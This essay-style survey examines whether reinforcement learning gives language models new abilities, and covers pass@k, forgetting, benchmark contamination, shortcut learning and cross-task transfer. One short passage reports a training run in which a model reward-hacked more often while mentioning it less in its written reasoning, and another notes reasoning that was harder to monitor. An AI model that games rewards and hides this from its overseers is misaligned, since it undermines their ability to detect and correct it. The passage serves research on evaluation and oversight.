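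Verma concludes that a model of this size fixes such bugs too rarely for this kind of RL to work. That may be right, but the project had only about 280 bugs to train on, and Verma accepts that this made things worse. A larger collection with some easier bugs might have given a different result.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested the same limit under more controlled conditions. The researchers trained some models only on worked examples of forward reasoning and others only on examples of backward reasoning. RL then helped the models apply what they knew to longer problems, but accuracy stalled at about 60 percent for the forward models and 50 percent for the backward ones. Models that had seen both strategies did better because RL could teach them which one to use, but it did not give the other models the strategy they lacked.

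### New ability or more dependable ability

Researchers disagree about whether this is a general limit of RL. Much of the argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of its attempts at a problem has a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

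Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to their base models, the same models before RL, on mathematics, coding and problems that include images. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In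 another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Because a model will guess some answers if given enough attempts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. They concluded that RL had made existing ability more dependable without creating new ability. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions let a model solve problems it could not solve before.

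Researchers at NVIDIA disagreed with Yue and colleagues in their work on ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a small model for much longer, using methods that kept its attempts varied. They argued that the pattern Yue and colleagues found appears in subjects where the base model is already well trained, and that RL can add a good deal elsewhere. But NVIDIA's later paper *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse.

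*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with thousands of attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so by this measure RL removed more ability than it added. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, RL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, but both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the base model even at the largest number of attempts tested.

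Work from 2026 mostly suggests that RL draws out abilities the base model already has, but also adds some. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but the study also found that longer training produced a modest real gain in reasoning. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They take this as proof that the knowledge was already there. It evidently was for most of the problems, but the rise in pass@256 is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

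Differences in training may explain some of the conflict. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL mostly sharpened existing ability when the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but both pass@1 and pass@32 rose when RL started directly from the pretrained model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model already solves. Some previously unsolvable problems became solvable, but others became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems can hide the gains.

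A developer can also use outside help to give a model an ability it lacks. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They gave it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, then used RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 in mathematics rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. This is encouraging for developers with access to a stronger model, but a developer whose model is already the best has to get the solutions from people or from the model's own rare successes.

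For someone trying to fix a weakness, raising the success rate from 12 to 96 percent is useful whether or not the model already had the ability before training. The dispute matters most for weaknesses where the success rate starts at or near zero. Most of these experiments used small models, so the limits observed may not apply to the largest ones.

Epoch AI's recorded runs on FrontierMath had together solved 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems by the time it tested GPT-5.4. Astra's score of 97.6 percent on the revised test corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Even if those 40 include all 20 problems solved earlier and all 12 that Epoch AI corrected, at least 8 others were unchanged and had not been solved by any model in those runs. This rough comparison suggests that newer models have gained real ability, though pretraining may have contributed as much as RL.

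### Forgetting

Training a language model on one task can damage its performance on another because the tasks share the model's weights. Each update changes the weights to improve performance on the current batch, without taking into account skills that the batch doesn't include. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

After training, ProRL's model no longer solved 175 questions that the base model had solved. Many such losses would not show up in an ordinary accuracy score. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, RL raised first-attempt accuracy from 4 to 28 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 percent and the trained model only 30.

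Supervised fine-tuning and RL seem to cause different kinds of loss. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems in both ways. Given 256 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model could solve at least as wide a range of problems as the original on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the RL-trained model could solve a narrower range on four. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that methods based on fine-tuning lowered scores outside mathematics, and that one of the alternatives it tested did not. Perhaps RL makes a model's answers less varied within a subject, while fine-tuning makes its answers more like the training examples even in other subjects. The experiments differed in too many ways to confirm this.

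Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old tasks into new training, or by training specialists separately and merging them, as the K2 team did. This seems to work fairly well at the largest companies. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every benchmark for which OpenAI's announcement gives both scores. But OpenAI chose those benchmarks, and it reports one loss, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests. Developers can only protect the skills they remember to test, and each weakness they fix adds another skill to test.

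### What "reliably" would require

We can't tell how reliably targeted investment works without knowing how many projects failed as well as how many succeeded. Ten successes could come from 11 projects or from 100. Mathematics, computer use and letter counting are well-known examples partly because models improved at them. Verma describes the published record in this field as "the small fraction of runs that worked".

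In a fair test, before training began, the developer would name the weaknesses it meant to fix, the budget for each and the score that would count as success. It would test on new tasks, test again after the next round of training, and publish every result. Even then, it would need at least 29 successes in a row to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that its success rate was above 90 percent. If the true rate were 90 percent, a run that long would still happen about 5 percent of the time.

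Companies publish their successes and rarely their failures, so nobody outside them knows how often targeted training works. They have little reason to publish more failures, since a list of failed projects would embarrass them and save their competitors money.

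## When a better score does not mean the weakness is gone

When a company reports fixing a weakness, its evidence is usually a higher benchmark score, but the weakness may still be there. A benchmark only samples the work people care about. OpenAI's spreadsheet test, for instance, is meant to represent all the spreadsheets a bank might ask a junior analyst to build, but a model could improve on the tasks in the test without improving much on the rest.

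A model's score can improve in three ways while the weakness remains. Leakage occurs when test questions or their answers get into the training data. Format practice makes the model better at the form of the test, such as picking one of four options, without teaching it more about the subject. The model can also learn a shortcut, a method that works on the kind of question the test asks but fails on other questions that need the same skill.

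### Leaked questions

Researchers can check for leakage by writing new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K, a test made up of school arithmetic problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of questions written to match. With one of the study's prompts, a small model specialised in mathematics had the largest drop, from 82.0 to 74.6 percent. Phi-3-mini had almost the same score on the old test, 81.8 percent, but fell only to 78.3. Harder questions alone should have lowered both scores by about the same amount, so the mathematics model had probably gained something from seeing the old questions. Its score on the new questions was still about nine tenths of its score on the old ones.

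*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took an easier approach and changed the names and numbers in existing questions. A model that has learned the method should still get the altered questions right, unlike one that has memorized the answers.

Both studies tested models that are long out of date, and more recent work looks for a subtler kind of leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. For example, one test question asks for a program that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same job.

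The researchers could do this for Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They searched 1 percent of the pretraining text and all the data from the later stages. Software turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picked out the training texts closest to each test question. A language model marked a pair as duplicates if it judged that learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, and so did 75.9 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. Developers' usual filters look mostly for matching strings of text, and the ones the researchers tried each removed at most 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

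They also found at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's RL data. (The Olmo team has since fixed this.) But we can't tell from a leak alone how much it raised the score. A model that had memorized all the leaked answers would score at least 49.5 percent. In *soft contamination*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, Olmo 3 scored only 36.9 percent on ZebraLogic. It seems not to have memorized all the leaked answers, perhaps because RL scores a model's attempts without showing it the solution.

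Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test's questions and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66 to about 87 percent on both halves. Training on texts that only resembled the questions barely helped. In a more realistic experiment, reworded duplicates made up 5 percent of 10,000 training examples, and accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 percentage points for Olmo 3 and two Qwen models.

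Developers who hold back some of a benchmark's questions as a check can miss this, because scores on those questions can rise too. The model had learned more than the answers to particular questions, but the researchers call the gain shallow because scores on related tests mostly did not improve.

The evidence that the gain was shallow is weaker than the evidence that there was a gain. The related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored about 28 percent, where guessing would give 24, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. For the logic puzzles, the related test was a set of science questions. The Python exercises had a much closer match in HumanEval, another programming test, where *soft contamination* reports a rise from 55.3 to 67.0 percent after training on reworded exercises. In that case the model seems to have learned some Python.

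Some developers now check their own training data for reworded test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks to find shared passages, near copies and tasks with the same meaning. That is manageable for 1,535 tasks, but a thorough search of trillions of tokens of pretraining text would take far more computation.

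### Practice at the format

A model can also gain points without having seen any of the questions, even in other words. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 pretrained models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They described a model's accuracy A, apart from random noise, by the formula

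A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, α is the rate at which accuracy rises after that point, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same pretraining compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

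The researchers chose November 2023 because that is about when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and worked questions to the pretraining text. To find out whether this explained the lead, they gave every model the same practice before testing it, using about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance. When they gave practice to only some of the older models, those models moved ahead of the others by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

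It is fairly clear that the newer models' lead on MMLU came mainly from being better at multiple choice. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, don't normally show the model a list of options. Software checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Scored this way, the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and had the models pick one, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Removing the options from MMLU cut their lead on that test from 6.8 points to 0.8.

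Results on GSM8K are harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples teaches a model much more than the format, so the newer models may have been ahead because they had learned more mathematics. Giving all the models the same practice removes the lead whether it came from knowing more mathematics or from familiarity with the test.

### When format practice is real learning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this practice cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train. The researchers propose giving all models the same preparation.

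Format practice can also uncover an ability that a test had missed. Older models normally had to reach about the scale of a model with 6.9 billion weights to beat guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, they only had to reach about the scale of a model with 410 million. The examples probably didn't teach the smaller models much of the general knowledge in MMLU. More likely, the models already had some of it but couldn't express it by choosing an option.

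*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports a similar result for one model tested at several stages of training. The model began to do well on analogies earlier in training when it could choose between given answers than when it had to produce its own. In cases like these, the lower score understates what the model can do, and training the model on the format makes the test more accurate.

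Whether practising a format is worth paying for depends partly on whether users' own work takes that format. The bankers who worked for OpenAI followed conventions such as italic percentages, which are part of the job, so a model that has practised them is more useful to a bank. But hardly anyone outside an exam needs a model to choose between four options.

*soft contamination* discusses a broader version of this reply, which is that developers may not need models that cope with unfamiliar tasks because they can train on all the common ones. The researchers accept this objection as valid, but they want people to be explicit about which kind of success a score represents. The objection supports the fixability claim, since a user with a common task doesn't care how the model learned it, but not the generality claim, which requires improvement on tasks that nobody trained for.

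### A puzzle solver that fails the easy puzzles

Shortcuts are hard to study in large models because so much else goes into their training. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on only the 15-puzzle. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order.

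Bhatia invented a language of 17 tokens for the puzzle, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark that the puzzle is solved. Each sentence begins with 16 tokens that describe the starting board and continues with the tiles to move, in order. A conventional algorithm, the "teacher", produced a million sentences by solving a million random boards. The model then learned to predict the next token, as a large model does in pretraining, but here the next token is usually the next move.

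The trained model solved 99.9 percent of randomly scrambled boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards it played exactly the teacher's moves, and on two of the other four it found a different solution. It had not seen any of the test boards in training. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements, so memorizing a million of them would barely have helped.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. After a few moves, it tried to move a tile that couldn't move, which ended the game. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves on these boards a probability of more than 97 percent.

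The failures came from the choice of training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. The 3,000 test boards were new to the model but were generated the same way, and the chance that they included such a board was only about one in a thousand. The test was therefore very unlikely to reveal the problem.

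The training sentences write out only the starting board, so the model had almost certainly never seen a nearly solved board written out, even though every solution passes through one just before its last move. The model seems to have learned to continue the teacher's solutions without learning what a solved puzzle looks like, whereas a person who can solve a badly scrambled board can also finish an easy one.

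Researchers call this kind of uneven ability jaggedness. Bhatia's model is an extreme case because it was trained only on scrambled puzzles, whereas a large model is trained on text about puzzles and many other subjects. The demonstration is good evidence that a near-perfect score can hide a basic failure, but not that large models often fail this way. Large models do sometimes pick up similar habits, as when the K2 team's model kept looking for a folder called "workspace".

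Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably fix the puzzle solver. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay, describes failures in older large models, including one on a sliding puzzle. The essayist is certain that training on such tasks would also fix those failures, but is troubled that all the models' other training had not.

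Training can also hide a shortcut without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty on shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The model used terms related to reward hacking 61 percent less often in that reasoning, and the share of reward hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

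### Telling the cases apart

Each explanation for a higher score predicts a different result when someone changes the test.

| Possible cause of the higher score | Change to the test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied questions in the training data | New questions of the same kind and difficulty | Most of the gain disappears |
| Reworded questions in the training data | Another test of the same skill, from a different source | The gain appears on the first test only |
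| Format practice | The same questions in another form | The gain appears in the practised form only |
| A shortcut | Cases the test rarely includes, especially easy ones | The model fails some of the easy cases |

Suppose a language model's score on building financial models of buyouts rises from 60 to 85 percent. To check whether the weakness is gone, the developer could hire different bankers to write new tasks about other companies, or give the instructions in a rambling email instead of the tidy format used in training. The developer could also give the language model a finished spreadsheet with no mistakes and ask it to correct any it finds. If it changes correct formulas, it has the same problem as Bhatia's puzzle solver on the solved board.

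A single result can still mislead, because a new test may be harder than the old one or measure something slightly different. Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapted their methods for AI, explains that when an animal passes a test, researchers try to rule out that it used an ability other than the one they meant to measure. One partial solution is to give the animal a set of tests and compare the results. The same approach suits language models, and it doesn't require access to their training data.

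Without such tests, arguments about a new model are hard to settle. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reports that when Google released Gemini 4 with impressive scores, some people said it struggled in real-world use, and Google stood by its performance. Both sides could be right if the users' tasks differ from those in the benchmarks. New tests built from tasks like the users' would help, provided the tests stayed private.

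## How far training on one task improves others

New tests of financial modelling can show whether a model has learned that skill, but not whether the same training made it better at reading contracts or fixing software. Improvement on those other tasks is called transfer. The fixability claim doesn't require transfer, because a developer could pay to fix every weakness separately, but the generality claim does. If training on 5,000 spreadsheet tasks also improved a model's legal work, the developer could save money by buying fewer legal tasks.

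Near transfer is improvement on tasks much like the training tasks, and far transfer is improvement on tasks with different subjects, tools or goals. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give the example of a model that has learned to shop on Amazon. Improvement at shopping on eBay would be near transfer, and improvement at mathematics would be far transfer. Many cases fall in between. Training can also make a model worse at other tasks, which is called negative transfer. The model may forget things it had learned, or it may pick up a habit that helps in training but causes mistakes elsewhere.

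### Measuring transfer

A controlled study starts with identical copies of one model. The researchers train each copy on a different domain, then test all of them on every domain, along with an untrained copy. The transfer from domain A to domain B is

T(A→B) = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B before training)

Because the copies start out the same, the training explains the differences between them, apart from some luck in each run.

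Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with two open models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They used RL in five simulated environments, where the model had to shop online, answer questions with a search engine, craft items in a game, do household chores or move around a grid. These are the larger model's scores, in percent, averaged over eight attempts per task:

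| Trained on | Shopping | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shopping | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the score in the practised environment by about 41 points on average, and in the other environments by 3.4, about a twelfth as much. Of the 20 scores in unpractised environments, 15 rose and 5 fell. Near transfer was much stronger than this far transfer. When the researchers trained the model on only the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 percent.

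Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and mostly found losses on the other tasks. The environments were shopping, household chores, a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In the main comparison, they started from a version of the model already trained to imitate recorded attempts. RL in any one environment then raised the score there by 20 to 61 points and lowered the scores in all three others, by about 4 points on average.

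The different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. The Llama model could hardly complete any shopping or laboratory tasks at first, so Liu and colleagues gave it some training on them before the experiment began. It therefore had newly learned skills that further training could weaken. The effect on other environments, whether positive or negative, was small compared with the gain from direct practice.

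### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Transfer looks stronger in some school subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train separate copies of Qwen2.5 on six domains, with 3,000 examples from each. The domains were mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a piece of code does without running it). Performance in mathematics, code and science improved a good deal when the model trained on other domains. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model trained on data from the same domain. The pattern was much the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

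Even in mathematics and code, scores rose much more on the easy tests than on the hard ones. The results may also overstate transfer because of how the researchers chose which version of each model to report. They tested each model repeatedly during training and kept the version with the best average over 13 tests from all the domains, so they were less likely to keep one that had improved in the domain it was trained on but got worse elsewhere.

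Two finished models, both built with RL from the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, show how narrow the gains can be. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which concentrates on mathematics, scored 47.5 percent on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but 0.5 percent on zebra puzzles, which require combining clues to fill in a grid. Cheng and colleagues' model, trained on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, scored 34.9 percent on the AIME problems and 45.2 percent on the puzzles. Intensive training in mathematics had apparently done almost nothing for a kind of reasoning that people would consider closely related.

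Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, report more striking transfer. They built programs that generate and grade over 100 kinds of reasoning task, and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.83 to 52.89 percent and the geometry score from 0.83 to 23.17 percent. But training on algebra lowered the score on a set of abstract pattern puzzles from 6.49 to 4.18 percent.

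It isn't clear how much of this gain is mathematical skill. Before the training, the model scored 48.5 percent on MATH, a standard benchmark of mathematics problems, so it probably knew more geometry than a score of 0.83 percent suggests. The training also rewarded the model for presenting its answers properly, which would help in every category. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, although in a related experiment such training barely helped with unseen games. These results are easier to explain if the model was learning how to answer this kind of question than if it was learning to reason better through games.

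The gain also depends on the model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of similar size on their mathematics tasks and tested them on MATH. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points and the Llama model gained 1.1. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random, an effect that was much weaker in other model families. A rise in a Qwen model's mathematics score after training on another task is therefore weak evidence that the task taught it mathematics. A copy of the model trained with random rewards would be a useful control.

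Training on mathematics can help a model with other subjects, but this seems to depend on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 47,000 mathematics examples. With RL, the model improved at mathematics and at other tasks, including some that involve little reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at tasks that involve little reasoning. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations more than RL did, and it altered the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task, while RL altered those of only a few relevant words. RL may do less damage to other skills than fine-tuning, though Liu and colleagues' results show that it doesn't always protect them.

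### Tools and working habits

Training on one subject can also teach a model a method that helps in others. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They tested the models on three sets of questions that also cover other subjects, such as physics, biology and business. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 44.7 percent without the tool and 38.7 percent when given the tool without any training. Training it to use the tool on mathematics problems alone raised the average to 53.2 percent. For the 32-billion-weight model, the corresponding averages were 51.8, 46.6 and 62.0 percent.

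Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned how to use the tool rather than facts about any subject. This makes sense because a program that solves an equation works equally well for a chemistry problem about gas pressures. But the scores don't separate skill with the tool from anything else the models learned by practising mathematics.

Surge AI, one of the companies that sell training tasks to AI developers, tested whether practice at office work helps with other jobs. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion weights, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. None of the tasks involved software engineering. They tested the model on 40 tasks held back from the same collection and on five outside benchmarks:

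| Test | Type of work | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back tasks | Office work | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Varied work with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing existing software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The outside benchmarks are again better evidence than the held-back tasks, which use the same simulated tools as the training. The gain of 9.6 points on Toolathlon is probably near transfer, because Surge modelled its training collection on that benchmark and reused some of its software. The software results are better evidence of far transfer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks, a gain that is unlikely to come from chance variation in which tasks it solved.

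Surge has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks have wide benefits, though Mehta and colleagues are open about the weaknesses of the test. They ran the full training only once. Before RL, the model also imitated 3,000 recordings of Kimi K2.6, another company's model, doing the office tasks. Some of the improvement at software may come from copying Kimi's way of working, which Kimi could have learned from software. Surge AI's post describes a case that suggests RL contributed as well. When asked to update a library catalogue, the model gathered the right evidence after imitation alone but never wrote the file, whereas after RL it wrote the file and checked it.

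Training on the same RL tasks a second and third time did not increase transfer. Performance got worse, and the researchers suspect that new kinds of task would have been more useful.

In a later Surge study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion weights. They trained it by RL on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on six outside coding benchmarks. All six scores rose, by 4.7 to 20 points. The 20-point rise was on a benchmark of only 20 projects, which were much longer than the training tasks. The model completed one of them before training and five after. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score rose from 67.4 to 82.0 percent, though the model was working through software it had not used in training.

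This is good evidence of transfer within coding, from a model closer in size to the leading ones, but it doesn't show whether training transfers to other fields. *K2-Horizon* described a similar gain on command-line work that none of its specialist models had trained for. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, gives some idea of where such gains stop. In one stage, training on about 4,000 coding-agent tasks raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, by 2.28 points. Scores fell by 0.20 points in competition mathematics and 0.48 in instruction following, so the coding practice did these skills little harm but didn't improve them.

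### Taking hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Another way to study transfer is to remove one subject from training and see how much of the skill remains. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, did this with hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot's new model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in the mid-training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

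The company then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. In its test, the model gets a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to take control of the program. That version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

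The removal therefore undid only 9.5 of the 57.2 points gained since Kimi K3, or about a sixth. The rest may have come from general training. Moonshot used much more RL than before, across hundreds of kinds of task, and programming and hacking both involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where a fault lies and testing the guess. The comparison suggests that, for a developer that wanted the skill, the security material would have added about ten points to a model that could already do most of the test.

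But the comparison doesn't show that a model could learn to hack without ever seeing security material. Moonshot removed this material only from the later stages of training, so the model may have read about software flaws during pretraining. The filter may also have missed some, and ordinary coding tasks often include fixing bugs that an attacker could use. The effect was also somewhat larger than it looks, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19.0 percent, and points are harder to gain as a score approaches 100.

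Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but was weak at hacking, which shows that hacking skill does not come automatically with general ability. A US government evaluation published by NIST also found the model behind in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so its own refusals probably don't explain the gap. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, which refuse requests for advanced attacks, so its training data would have contained few examples of them.

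The large rise since Kimi K3 probably came partly from coding practice, partly from security material that survived the filtering, and partly from practice that brought out knowledge acquired in pretraining. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Moonshot has not released the version that scored 90.5 percent.

### Why training helps or harms other skills

The simplest cause of transfer is that two tasks share a step. In the experiment by Xi and colleagues, practice at answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1 percent. Before training, the model pasted the customer's whole request into the shop's search box and then struggled to sort through the results. After the search training, it searched for the key details and picked out the relevant information, which is almost the same skill it had practiced when answering questions.

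Superficial similarity is a poor guide to which tasks share steps, though. The simulated laboratory in Liu and colleagues' study works much like the household simulation, but has more objects and longer procedures. Yet household training lowered the laboratory score from 18.0 to 10.0 percent, while training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0 percent. Across the study's four environments, training preserved other skills better when the environment gave the model more information to sort through and required longer plans, but four environments are too few to establish a general rule.

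Another possible cause is what the model learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included a lot of mathematics, code and science, but much less about zebra puzzles. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training in almost any domain can bring out abilities the model already has, but that it needs examples of unfamiliar skills to learn them. This would explain why logic and tables needed their own data. It also fits their finding that training on other domains improved easy mathematics more than hard mathematics, if the model already knew how to do the easy problems. But nobody outside Alibaba, which makes Qwen, can check the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis.

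General working habits are the most interesting candidate for transfer, because they could help with almost any long task. Before its coding training, the trillion-weight Kimi model often failed narrowly. On one benchmark, its typical failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. In one case it built nearly all of the feature but put two functions in the wrong place, which caused 16 of 137 tests to fail. After training, the model was more careful about such requirements. When it had to write a decompression program and had no compressed files to test it on, it first wrote a compressor to make some.

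The office-work study found similar changes. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model ran formal tests rose from 37.5 to 73.3 percent, even though its training included no software engineering. Mehta and colleagues mostly compared attempts where the original model failed and the trained one succeeded, so their examples may make the change look more consistent than it was. The rise in testing is stronger evidence because it covers all 731 tasks. If habits are the main cause of transfer, it should be largest where a model has the necessary knowledge but works carelessly, and small where it lacks that knowledge.

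Negative transfer can also come from habits learned in training. In Xi and colleagues' grid environment, the model gets a list of the available actions at every step. After training there, the 7-billion-weight model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 percent, and the researchers argue that it had come to depend on the list. This explanation is sensible but incomplete, because the same training raised the 3-billion-weight model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4 percent.

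Training on harder problems can also lower performance on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier problems from their mathematics data, the model's score on one mathematics competition rose from 52.1 to 58.4 percent, but its score on a simple programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

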